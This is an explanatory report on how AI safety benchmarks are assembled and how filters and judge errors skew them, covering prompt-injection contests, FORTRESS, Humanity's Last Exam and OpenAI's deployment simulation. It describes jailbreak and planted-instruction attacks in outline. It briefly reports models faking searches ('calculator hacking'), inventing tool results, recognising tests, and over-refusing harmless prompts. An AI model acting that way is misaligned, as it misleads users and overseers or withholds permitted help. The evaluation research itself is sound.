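Gray Swan shares the contest's full records, including the failed attempts, with the British and American government institutes. Either institute could rerun a random sample of the failed attempts on a new model.

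Gray Swan also gives each participating company the attacks on its own models and on open models. For Anthropic, that would include 48% of the benchmark's attacks (337 on Claude models and 957 on open models). Gray Swan shares them to help companies make their models more robust, but a company that trains on these attacks will do better on the benchmark than one that never saw them.

### The scores now in use

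Early scores on these tests left plenty of room for improvement. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported in November 2025 that one strong attack from a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, and an attacker with 100 tries succeeded in 63%.

By June 2026, recent Claude models had nearly saturated ART. Anthropic announced in the system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (the model's safety report) that it would stop using ART as its main test of prompt injection. ART's replacement, the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. The attacks apparently come from a later contest than the one Dziemian and colleagues describe, because the models attacked included the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic marks those two models' scores as not directly comparable with the rest.

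The new set also has a different selection rule, and includes only attacks that worked on many of the target models. Anthropic says the same about ART, although the original paper describes only the stricter judge and the quota. This rule removes many one-off successes and probably favours the powerful attacks that players found on strong models. But like OR-Bench's requirement of three refusals, it hides weaknesses that only one model has.

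*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, July 2026) reported IPI scores for several newer models. Attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. If every attempt on Sol had an independent 3.1% chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed about 38% of the time. The real figure is much lower, probably because the successes are concentrated in a few scenarios while Sol resists nearly everything in the others. The 15-attempt success rate therefore depends a lot on which scenarios the organisers include.

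Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison of models on 17 benchmarks, has the most recent results. In December 2026, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best on prompt injection, according to iAfrica. Attackers succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time against Argon and 2.5% of the time against Carbon. Anthropic's models were close behind, and Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* puts Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, at 64.7%.

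The prompt-injection attacks probably come from contests, since the tracker allows the same 15 attempts as IPI, but neither news report gives their source. Twelve of the 17 benchmarks are new benchmarks Gray Swan developed with Nvidia, and neither report suggests that their items came from contests. Combining the tracker's scores with the July ones would also be unwise, because Opus 5's 2.0% would beat Argon's 2.3%, yet the tracker puts Argon first. Either the test has changed or the tracker doesn't include Opus 5.

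The test still separates strong models from weak ones, but not the best models from one another. On a 28-scenario test like IPI, one scenario in which the attacker always succeeded would add 3.6 points to a model's score, more than Argon's whole score.

### An African contest with stricter checks

In March and April 2026, the contest platform Zindi and GSMA, a trade association for mobile phone companies, ran a contest to attack models that developers had trained or deployed in Africa. Zindi's *The African Trust & Safety LLM Challenge* (2026) reports that 320 people submitted 42,329 attacks, competing for a total of $5,000 in prizes. The African Trust and Safety LLM Benchmark, published in July, contains 4,216 of them, about a tenth.

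Zindi removed incomplete entries, then used software that compares meanings across languages to remove near-copies. Two models, Aya Expanse and Qwen 2.5, scored each remaining attack out of 20, and Claude Sonnet settled disagreements. Finally, Zindi reran the attacks on their target models and kept those that worked consistently.

These checks address two problems in Gray Swan's 2026 set, where reworded copies could stay and one success was enough to keep an attack. But Zindi doesn't say how many reruns each attack had to pass or how many attacks each step removed. It also doesn't mention having people who speak the languages check the AI judges, which would be especially useful for languages that are rare in models' training data.

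tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* treats those eight as the full list, but Zindi counts 18. The shares in GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark* explain the difference, because its eight "top languages" add up to 95%. Swahili has 33.4% of the tests, Hausa 21.6%, Yoruba 14.1% and Igbo 9.3%, while the other ten languages and the mixed-language prompts share about 5%.

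The choice of target models probably shaped this mix. In *Probing the Safety Frontier of African-Language LLMs*, Yehoshua (2026), one of the players, attacked N-ATLaS, a model for Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba, and Pawa-Gemma-Swahili-2B, a small Swahili model. These four languages have the most tests in the benchmark. Amharic, which is widely spoken in Ethiopia, has about 140 tests, an average of fewer than nine for each of the benchmark's 16 risk categories. That is too few to show whether a safeguard is weak on a particular risk in Amharic.

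The scoring system affected the mix too. Diversity made up 20% of a player's score, and the judges gave marks for cultural specificity. The benchmark includes 39 attack techniques, and the most common, role-play, accounts for only 12.9%. This is good coverage, but it reflects what the contest rewarded, so it can't be used to estimate how people in Africa usually attack chatbots.

The benchmark also does not yet show how well leading models handle these attacks. Tech.africa points out that the organisers published no scores for any model. An attack that reliably works on a Swahili model with two billion parameters may fail on a much larger one.

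### Puzzles and real attacks

In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, Le, Goh and Tang (2026) criticise two 2023 collections of attacks, HackAPrompt and Tensor Trust. HackAPrompt was a contest where players tried to make a model print phrases such as "I have been PWNED". Tensor Trust is an online game where players try to trick a model into letting them into one another's accounts. Le and colleagues, who work on safeguards for the Singapore government's chatbots, say that such attacks are designed to solve puzzles. A safeguard might learn to recognise the style of the game and still miss a realistic attempt to steal data.

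The criticism applies less to Gray Swan's contests, where players have to make an agent do something a real attacker might want, such as leak a medical record. But the fake control panel that worked in 21 scenarios looks like a trick from a game. Le and colleagues' alternative isn't a record of real attacks either, since GPT-4o generated its 159 prompts through automated search.

Supporters of contests usually argue that skilled people with a reason to win will find weaknesses that automated methods miss. In an article published by its parent agency, NIST, the American government's AI testing centre, CAISI, calls contests "a unique way to assess" how secure AI systems are under pressure. FAR.AI's results give this view some support, because attacks that an expert assembled by hand worked far more often than random combinations of the same parts, but combining parts at random is a weak automated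 method. A fair test would give people and a good automated attacker the same scenarios and the same number of tries, and neither of Gray Swan's contest papers reports such a test.

Anthropic's system card allows a rough comparison of human and automated attackers. In a week-long contest, people succeeded on 0.41% of their attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 in coding scenarios and 0.1% against Sonnet 5. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, had 200 tries at each of 40 other coding scenarios and succeeded on 7.03% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.31% against Sonnet 5. It succeeded at least once against Opus 4.8 in 23 of the 40 scenarios and against Sonnet 5 in 7.

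This comparison shows that a contest can miss a large difference between two models. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 tied at 0.19% across all scenarios in the week-long contest, and they were almost level on IPI, at 5.5% and 5.9% within 15 attempts. The comparison doesn't show that programs are better attackers than people, because the scenarios and the number of tries differ, and Shade's developers use what they learn from human attackers to improve it.

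### FORTRESS: paid experts and a legal taxonomy

Employing experts gives the builder more control over what a benchmark covers. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) defines three areas with ten subcategories, based on American and international laws on matters such as chemical weapons, terrorism and organised crime. Experienced attackers at Scale AI wrote 500 prompts to cover these areas. Each prompt has its own four to seven yes-or-no questions, and a model's risk score is the average percentage of questions to which a panel of three AI judges answers yes.

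The legal taxonomy ensures that every area is covered, but unevenly. There are 87 prompts on terrorism and only 9 on illegal weapons.

Knight and colleagues give no rule for how many models a prompt had to work on, so FORTRESS has no stated difficulty filter. But the experts tried their tactics on current models before writing the final prompts, so difficulty influenced the items from the start. When each prompt is scored by the worst answer from any of the 26 tested models, the average risk score is 89 out of 100. Nearly all the prompts must therefore get something harmful out of at least one model. One would expect this if the experts kept the tactics that worked, although testing as many as 26 models would raise the score anyway.

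The models that the experts practised on, and related models, are at a disadvantage. The researchers tried to limit this by splitting the work roughly equally among models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and a group of other developers. This spreads the disadvantage across the big developers, but a company whose models nobody practised on could still benefit.

They also tested five open models that had not been used to write the prompts, and concluded from the similar pattern of scores that there was little bias. The five had an average risk score of about 54, compared with 42 for all 26 models, so the prompts don't seem to have been easier for them. But the five may have weaker safeguards, which could hide an advantage. Two of them are also Llama models from Meta, one of the companies whose models the experts used. Running all 26 models on prompts written without any model's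 help would be a better check.

FORTRESS pairs every harmful prompt with a harmless version to test for needless refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score, 14, but refused 21.8% of the harmless prompts. DeepSeek-R1 refused only 0.6% and had the highest risk score, 78. Gray Swan's ART and IPI benchmarks don't include harmless versions. An agent that ignored every instruction in the emails and documents it read would score perfectly on planted instructions but be useless for some ordinary tasks.

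The twins are easy, however. One harmful prompt asks for a modern version of a famous 1950 robbery, with details of how the robbers disable the security systems, while its twin just asks for an account of the original robbery. Half of the models refused about 3% or fewer of the twins. No difficulty filter selected the twins, so they can show that a model refuses far too much, but they are less useful for comparing models that refuse only borderline requests. The robbery twin also drops the fictional update along with the harm, so it can't show whether a model would refuse a harmless request presented in the same way as an attack.

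## Humanity's Last Exam and jailbreak judges: filters that collect marking errors

Contest attacks enter a benchmark when a judge marks them as successful, and judges make mistakes. A filter that keeps only these attacks discards thousands whose responses the judge correctly marked as harmless, but it keeps every attack the judge wrongly marked as successful. These errors can therefore make up much of the finished test even if they were rare in the candidate pool.

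Suppose attackers make 10,000 attempts on a well-defended model, and 1% succeed. A judge that catches 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 2% of the failed attempts is right about 98% of the time. It flags 90 successes and 198 failed attempts, so only about 31% of the 288 flagged attempts are real successes. The measured attack success rate is 2.9%, while the true rate is 1%.

The same judge is much more reliable when more of the attacks work:

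| Attempts that truly succeed | Real successes flagged | False alarms | Flagged attempts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,800 | 160 | 92% |
| 5% | 450 | 190 | 70% |
| 1% | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 200 | 4% |

As safeguards improve, a judge's positive verdict is therefore weaker evidence that a jailbreak worked. Contests that test agents against planted instructions partly avoid this problem, because a program can often check whether the agent took the harmful action.

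Rerunning the kept attacks removes lucky successes, but it may not remove marking errors. Suppose the 90 real attacks work every time. If the 198 false alarms were one-off mistakes, only about 4 will recur, and the measured success rate on a rerun will fall to about 33%. But some attacks may reliably produce responses that mislead the judge, such as long, confident answers with nothing useful in them. If all 198 are like that, the rerun will show a success rate of 100%, and the builder will have no reason to suspect that most of the attacks don't work.

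### Wrong labels among the hardest images

Guo (2026, *Hard or Mislabeled?*) measured this effect on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 possible labels. People have relabelled its 50,000 validation images twice, so Guo could tell which original labels were wrong. According to the main relabelling, 11.1% were wrong. Guo then kept only the images that classifiers got "wrong" according to the original labels. When the filter was one older classifier, 28% of the remaining images were mislabelled. Of the images that all 66 classifiers in the main group got "wrong", 61% were mislabelled.

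The share of wrong labels after filtering is

θ = π × c / f

where π is the share before filtering, c the share of mislabelled images that survive the filter, and f the share of all images that survive. The 66-classifier filter kept 3.8% of the images, so c works out at about 21%. Fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled images survived.

Only 11% of the survivors were the kind of item a builder wants, a correctly labelled picture of a single object that none of the 66 models could name. Guo also selected the same number of images by finding those where the classifiers had the least confidence in the original label, a common way to look for labelling errors. Of these images, 77% were also in the filtered set. Wrong labels may also help explain why people disagreed more about the items that survived AFLite.

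### How Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) tests expert knowledge and has no hostile items, but its filter works much like a jailbreak filter. Its errors are unusually well documented because several teams have rechecked its answers.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) is a set of 2,500 questions that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected from nearly 1,000 experts, who competed for $500,000 in prizes. The organisers first tested each question on several leading models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. A question with an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question passed only if at most one got it right.

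GPT-4o marked the models' answers by comparing them with the question writer's answer. If the writer's answer was wrong, a model that answered correctly was marked wrong, and the question passed the filter. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. If the writer's answer had been wrong in 5% of the attempts and all of those questions had passed, they would have made up about 27% of the 13,000.

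Reviewers with graduate degrees then rated the questions and suggested improvements. The organisers and a smaller group of reviewers chose the final set. The reviewers did not have to check a solution if that would take more than five minutes, so they could spot a vague or easy question but would have missed many wrong answers to questions meant to require graduate-level expertise.

### Between one in six and one in three

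In 2025 FutureHouse, a research lab that builds AI systems for science, audited the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam using human reviewers and AI tools. It concluded that published literature contradicted about 29% of the answers or showed them to be misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The lab also released a smaller set of questions it had vetted.

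The organisers replied with lower figures. They had audited two samples of 300 questions, removing or revising problem questions after the first. They put the final rate of expert disagreement at 15.4% for the whole public set. A separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions found a rate of about 18%. That rate rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure, when they counted a question as flawed if a single reviewer objected.

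Much of the gap therefore comes from how many people must object to a question. Phan and colleagues argue for several reviewers and a reply from the question's writer, because one reviewer sometimes knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter. That is a good reason not to rely on a single objection. But question writers have an interest in defending their own questions, so the organisers' procedure could keep some bad ones.

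Later checks found errors in other subjects too. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions and found that 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) went through all 2,500 questions. They verified 668 without changes, revised 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. The 1,143 revisions overstate the number of marking errors, because some changed only the explanation, which doesn't count towards a model's score.

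The model scores give a better idea of how many questions had errors that mattered. The corrections raised seven models' accuracy by about 8 to 12 points across all the text-only questions, and by 30 to 40 points on those where the revisers had changed the wording or the answer. If accuracy on the other questions stayed the same, dividing the first gain by the second suggests that about a quarter of the questions had been changed in this way. Some of these gains may be too large, because the revisers used models' answers as part of their evidence. The models' ranking didn't change, except that one tie was broken.

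None of these audits covered the questions that models had answered correctly before submission, so they can't show how much of the error rate comes from the filter and how much from the difficulty of writing expert questions.

Errors in HLE's answer key make models look less capable than they are. If 15% of an exam's key is wrong, a perfect solver will score about 85%. False alarms in a jailbreak test similarly make models look less safe, because even a perfectly safe model will appear to fail if the judge keeps flagging its harmless replies.

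### Checking jailbreak judges against people

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judges with human ratings. The researchers attacked four open models, ranging from 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 100 requests from HarmBench. An automated judge from the StrongREJECT project scored the responses. People then rated 6,642 of the responses it had flagged, from 1 for a clear refusal to 5 for full compliance. A response rated 3 or higher counted as harmful, even if its instructions wouldn't have worked.

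By the paper's counts, people rated 1,437 of the flagged responses harmful and 5,205 harmless, so only about 22% of the flags were right. (The paper attaches the percentages the wrong way round, giving 78% as harmful. That can't be right, because it also reports that each higher rating was rarer than the last, so ratings of 3 to 5 must make up less than 60% of the total.)

The researchers then chose 2,746 of these responses, half of them harmful, and tested four other judges on them. The judges' average accuracy was below 60%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Their accuracy depended on both the attack and the model. HarmBench's judge was right on 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to direct requests, but on 58% of the larger Gemma model's. JailJudge, another of the four, had its worst result on Llama with an attack that uses a judge's scores to guide its search. Given one harmful and one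 harmless response to that attack, it scored the harmful one higher only 48% of the time.

A positive verdict was particularly unreliable for Best-of-N, an attack that sends up to 10,000 slightly altered copies of a request and counts as successful if the judge flags any response. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000 would credit the attack with a success on 63% of requests even if all 10,000 responses to each were harmless. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of all the attacks, but it had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged responses that people confirmed.

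They also calculated how many flagged responses it takes to be 95% confident that at least one is actually harmful. If the judge's errors are independent, the formula for repeated tries applies, 1 − (1 − q)^N, where q is now the share of flagged responses that are harmful and N is the number of flagged responses. It takes 8 flagged responses when q is 31%, as in the worked example, and 13 when q is 22%. The researchers therefore recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first. This helps less if the errors are not independent, because a request that consistently misleads the judge could produce a hundred flagged responses that are all harmless.

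### The study's own filter

People rated only responses that the StrongREJECT judge had flagged, because rating the rest would have used up the budget on obvious refusals. The researchers say this probably left fewer refusals in their data. They think it explains why responses were already fairly harmful early in an attack's search and did not become more harmful as it continued.

The filter also affects the comparison with a coin flip. A judge that always agreed with the StrongREJECT judge would call all 2,746 responses harmful and score exactly 50%. It could still be right about nearly all responses, including refusals, like the judge in the worked example, which is right 98% of the time overall but only 31% of the time when it flags a response. The finding therefore applies only to flagged responses, which are the ones a builder keeps when selecting successful attacks.

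The study also can't show how many successes the StrongREJECT judge missed. Timm and colleagues could estimate this for FAR.AI's judge because their human check included responses the judge had marked harmless.

### What checking costs, and what it misses

The most direct remedy is for people to review everything the filter keeps. At five minutes each, the 288 flagged responses in the worked example would take 24 hours, compared with about 830 hours for all 10,000. If the reviewers recognise 95% of the real successes and wrongly confirm 5% of the false alarms, they will keep about 86 real successes and 10 false alarms, making the benchmark about 90% real successes.

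How well a review works depends on what reviewers can check in the time they have. For ImageNet-A, another set of images that a classifier got wrong, people selected clear pictures of single objects. When one annotator relabelled a sample for Guo, about 10% of the labels were wrong, roughly the same as in ImageNet as a whole. HLE's reviewers couldn't check a graduate-level answer at a glance. Anyone can see that a model has complied with a jailbreak, but it can take an expert to tell whether its instructions are dangerous.

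Strict review can also shrink a test greatly. Guo started with 5,735 images that at least 50 classifiers got wrong and kept only the 444 that showed a single, correctly labelled object according to both relabellings. These images were still hard, as held-out models averaged 44% on them, compared with 22% on the unchecked set.

Reviewing only a sample costs less, and the builder can use it to correct the overall rate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the formula for human markers who make known errors, and it applies to automated judges too:

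true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (share of successes caught − false-alarm rate)

In the worked example, this gives (2.88% − 2%) / (90% − 2%) = 1%, the right answer. If the builder had estimated the false-alarm rate at 2.5% instead of 2%, the result would be 0.4%. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) also recommends checking judges on a human-labelled sample and correcting the success rate. Because a judge's accuracy depends on the model and the attack, one sample isn't enough for all of them. The correction doesn't show which of the 288 attacks to remove.

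Adding a second judge takes only one more model call for each flagged response. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, it will confirm 81 real successes and about 4 false alarms, so 95% of the kept attacks will be real. If it repeats half of the first judge's false alarms, only 45% will be real. The second case may be more realistic. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges were sometimes nearly unanimous and wrong, and one judge with 54% accuracy overall was right on only 17% of the responses that the others all got wrong.

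Newer models also miss some of the same errors. Guo counted an image as mislabelled only if Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both flagged it. On filtered ImageNet images, 86% of the images flagged by both were mislabelled, and this method found 68% of the wrong labels. On ImageNet-A, it found only one of the 14 errors the human annotator had found.

Requiring an attack to work on many requests, as FAR.AI does, also protects against marking errors. Scattered false alarms at a rate of 2% would almost never add up to success on 54 of 72 requests. But this takes many more runs, and it doesn't help if the attack misleads the judge every time.

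*A Coin Flip for Safety* also offers ReliableBench, a set of the 41 requests on which its judges were most accurate, averaging 70%. Some of the improvement over the full set may be luck, since the researchers used the same ratings to choose the requests and to measure accuracy. Dropping the other 59 requests also reduces coverage and could remove harms that are hard to judge, such as subtle propaganda.

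These remedies all deal with false alarms. To find missed successes, the builder has to check discarded responses. In the worked example, 10 of the 9,712 discarded responses are real successes, and a random sample of 300 has about a 27% chance of including at least one. If the sample contains none, there could still be as many as about 97 missed successes, more than the 90 that the judge identified.

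The builder is more likely to find marking errors by starting with discarded responses that open with a refusal and then continue at length. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* reports that putting one refusal sentence in front of a harmful response changed general-purpose models' verdicts in 39% to 88% of cases.

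## OpenAI's Production Benchmarks: hard conversations beside ordinary traffic

Most benchmark builders can't compare a filtered test with ordinary use, because they have no record of what ordinary users say to a chatbot. OpenAI has these records, and since 2025 it has used them for a deliberately hard test called Production Benchmarks. More recently, it has estimated how often a new model would break its rules in normal traffic. It reports both in its system cards.

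### From a saturated test to a hard one

OpenAI's older test consisted of requests for content that the company's policies forbid. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the new agent responded safely to between 98.8% and 100% of the requests in every category, about the same as an earlier model, o3. OpenAI concluded that the test was no longer useful for detecting small changes in safety. A month later, OpenAI repeated in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that it would soon stop publishing the test's results.

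The replacement uses longer conversations in several languages, and it did separate the two models. The agent responded safely to 80.3% of the conversations about threatening harassment, compared with 67.2% for o3. The agent also scored higher than o3 in the other ten categories.

Some of that gap may come from how OpenAI chose the conversations. It later explained that it built the test around cases where its existing models "were not yet giving ideal responses". OpenAI doesn't name those models, but if o3 was one of them, it was at the same disadvantage as the filter models in the AFLite experiments, while the newer agent was not.

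In 2025 OpenAI described the conversations as representative of production data, which a reader could easily take to mean typical ones. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026), OpenAI states more clearly that they represent "challenging examples from production data" and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

### Why 17.8% and 0.056% can't be divided

The GPT-5.5 card reports both a score on the hard test and an estimate for ordinary traffic. On the hard harassment conversations, GPT-5.5 scored 0.822, so it failed on 17.8%. OpenAI estimated that in ordinary traffic, a grader would mark GPT-5.5's response as potentially breaking the harassment policy in about 0.056% of conversation turns.

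The 17.8% is a share of conversations that OpenAI selected because they were hard and concerned harassment. The 0.056% is a share of all turns, including requests for recipes or spreadsheet help, where harassment was unlikely to come up. Because these are shares of different things, the 318-fold gap between them doesn't mean that the hard test exaggerates the danger 318 times.

The traffic rate is the product of two numbers:

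share of all turns flagged = share of turns where harassment could arise × failure rate on those turns

OpenAI publishes neither number, and the ratio of 318 is consistent with very different failure rates. If harassment could arise in 1% of turns, GPT-5.5 would fail on 5.6% of those turns, and the hard test would overstate the failure rate about threefold. If it could arise in 0.315% of turns, the failure rate would be 17.8%, the same as on the hard test. If it could arise in only 0.1%, the failure rate would be 56%, and the hard conversations would be easier than the ordinary ones on that subject.

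To measure how much the selection matters, OpenAI would need to grade a random sample of the harassment-related conversations in its traffic the same way it graded the hard ones.

### Replacing the last reply

OpenAI can't observe a model's behaviour in public before releasing it, so it tests the model on conversations people had with the previous one. For GPT-5.5 it used recent conversations with GPT-5.4 Thinking, after removing identifying details. It kept each conversation up to the user's last message, had GPT-5.5 write a new reply, and used an automated grader to label that reply.

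This keeps the mix of subjects close to normal, but the users were reacting to the old model. Someone trying to get around GPT-5.4's refusals might have tried something different against GPT-5.5, and the method can't show what. The mix of conversations also changes over time, and the test environment doesn't perfectly reproduce the real one.

OpenAI checked the method by having GPT-5.4 rewrite its own replies. A perfect simulation would have produced bad responses at the same rates as the original traffic, apart from chance. The rates differed, and OpenAI acknowledges that its estimates are sometimes significantly biased. It also expects the real rates to be lower than estimated, because the estimates leave out the other safeguards around the model.

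### Translations that counted as hate

GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 for avoiding hateful content on the hard test, compared with 0.943 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI found that the lower score came from requests to translate text containing forbidden content, and its policies allow such translations.

A difficulty filter tends to select items with this kind of marking error. GPT-5.4 failed on only 5.7% of the set, so GPT-5.5 may simply have been more willing to translate, in which case the test penalised it for being helpful.

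By July, GPT-5.5's score for hate had risen to a perfect 1.000 in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). OpenAI had merged the hate and harassment tests by then, but the merger alone can't explain the rise. GPT-5.5 had failed on 13.2% of one set and 17.8% of the other, so its failure rate on the combined set should have been between those two rates. The conversations, the grading or the version of GPT-5.5 must also have changed.

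GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 have the same scores in the July table as in the April one in every category. OpenAI therefore seems to have carried those scores over and retested only GPT-5.5, whose scores changed in seven of the eight categories. Its failure rate on violent wrongdoing, for example, rose from 2.1% to 6.0%. Differences between GPT-5.5 and the older models in the July table may partly reflect changes to the test.

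Some of the categories are also small. The extremism scores in the two tables are 1.000, 0.981, 0.962 and 0.925, which match zero, one, two and four failures in a set of 53 conversations. If the set is that size, GPT-5.5's apparent decline from GPT-5.4's perfect score comes from four conversations, and a gap that large could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.12).

### Which test predicted what happened after release?

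OpenAI sees what its models do after release, so it can check which kind of test better predicts problems. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues made this comparison in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, using about 1.3 million conversations to study GPT-5 and its successors up to GPT-5.4. They call their method of replacing final replies "deployment simulation".

Nine categories of forbidden content appear in both kinds of test. These are the results for the change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, with the hard test as a failure rate and the other columns as flagged turns per 100,000:

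| Category | Hard test (%) | Simulated traffic | Real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.8 → 1.3 | 0.8 → 4.6 |
| Hate | 2.1 → 5.7 | 14.3 → 25.1 | 17.8 → 39.0 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.9 → 3.4 | 7.3 → 7.9 | 7.2 → 12.3 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.1 → 2.9 | 26.2 → 15.9 | 24.9 → 15.9 |
| Self-harm | 4.7 → 1.3 | 6.2 → 5.5 | 5.0 → 3.7 |
| Sexual content | 3.9 → 6.7 | 100.3 → 92.1 | 88.7 → 110.2 |
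| Graphic violence | 9.1 → 16.9 | 9.5 → 11.5 | 11.4 → 13.7 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 7.7 → 0.0 | 19.7 → 12.0 | 13.2 → 11.4 |
| Harassment | 19.0 → 21.0 | 37.6 → 36.5 | 56.0 → 63.4 |

The hard test is a poor guide to which problems are most common in real traffic. GPT-5.4 failed three times as often on harassment as on sexual content in the hard test, but sexual content was the more frequent problem in real traffic. It had no hard-test failures on non-violent wrongdoing, yet graders flagged 11.4 of every 100,000 real turns for it. No single factor would convert hard-test rates into real ones, because the hard-test rate was about 60 times the real rate for sexual content and more than 1,200 times for graphic violence.

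A more modest use of the hard test is to predict whether a problem will grow or shrink. Across three changes of model, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them, and the hard test in 7.

Three of the hard test's six misses were for extremism, where every model had a perfect score and the test therefore predicted no change. Without extremism, simulation got 9 of 10 predictions right and the hard test got 7 of 10. That difference is much smaller, but the extremism misses still count, because perfect scores on a small set of hard conversations did not predict a more than fivefold rise in the real rate, which remained very low.

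With small changes included, simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 20 of 27 cases and the hard test in 16. For GPT-5.4 alone, each was right in 7 of 9. The hard test's record also depends on which version of its scores is used. Williams and colleagues put GPT-5.2's failure rate on hate at 2.1%, so the test correctly predicted a rise with GPT-5.4. The GPT-5.5 card puts GPT-5.2's rate at 7.3%, and with that figure the test would have wrongly predicted a fall.

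### Predicting the actual rates

The researchers also tried to predict real rates from hard-test scores. For each category, they fitted a line on logarithmic scales to the results for three earlier models, then used it to convert GPT-5.4's hard-test score into a predicted rate. Three points are very few for fitting a line with two unknowns. For non-violent wrongdoing, the method predicted 0.7 flagged turns per 100,000, but the real figure was 11.4.

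Simulation came closer to the real rate in six of the nine categories. The hard test did better on harassment, where the real rate was 63.4 per 100,000, the hard test predicted 47.6 and simulation predicted 36.5. Simulation's overall advantage was narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.047), but the researchers don't treat this as confirmation because they corrected an error in the hard-test predictions after seeing the real outcomes, which made the hard test look better.

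The team had planned to make the forecasts before GPT-5.4's release, and registered a first set on 6 March 2026. They improved the simulation after the release and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The forecasts were therefore blind to the outcomes, but OpenAI couldn't have used the final ones to decide whether to release the model.

Another comparison tested simulation against the much simpler prediction that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. It covered 20 categories, including forms of dishonesty such as inventing tool results. Simulation was closer in 11 of the 20, but it was not significantly better overall (p = 0.66).

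The researchers emphasise that simulation was more accurate than the simple prediction of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This subset puts the simple prediction at a disadvantage, because it is by definition wrong by at least that factor in every one of them. Nobody can know before release which categories will be in the subset. Still, a prediction of no change can never warn of a new problem, and getting such warnings is a large part of the reason for testing.

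The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had done a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the real environment, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5.

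### What each kind of test can miss

A random sample of traffic will usually miss very rare events. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of including one. Hard tests are useful for such failures because they concentrate on situations where something is likely to go wrong. Williams and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by sampling risky conversations more heavily, then reweighting the results to correct for the oversampling. The same reweighting worked on the filtered image tests.

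Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of the model's transcripts from several traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real traffic and 5.1% from simulated traffic. The traditional tests covered subjects such as coding, mathematics and scheming. They didn't include the Production Benchmarks, which might be harder to recognise because they start from real conversations.

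Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's traffic, so the team repeated the experiment with public WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. Those simulations correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 64% of comparisons. Their predicted rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI traffic. This is a fairly good result for old public data, and builders of other benchmarks could use the same method to check a filtered test against conversations closer to ordinary use.

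### Two tests of GPT-5.6

The two kinds of test pointed to different problems in GPT-5.6 Sol, the main model in the next family. On the hard test, Sol's failure rate on gore, OpenAI's new name for graphic violence, was 29%, up from 20% for GPT-5.5. The simulation found no significant change in gore but predicted a 40% increase in forbidden sexual content, from about 0.05% of turns to 0.07%. On the hard test, Sol scored slightly better than GPT-5.5 on sexual content.

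Both disagreements could be partly due to chance. The gore scores are consistent with a set of 65 conversations, on which Sol would have failed 19 and GPT-5.5 would have failed 13, a difference too small to be statistically significant. In the simulation, OpenAI accepted a one-in-ten chance of a false alarm for each category. If it tested about ten categories, it should expect about one false alarm even if nothing had changed.

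Both test results could also be correct. A model can get worse on the few conversations that earlier models handled badly without noticeably changing the results across all its traffic. It can also get slightly worse across many ordinary conversations that the hard test leaves out.

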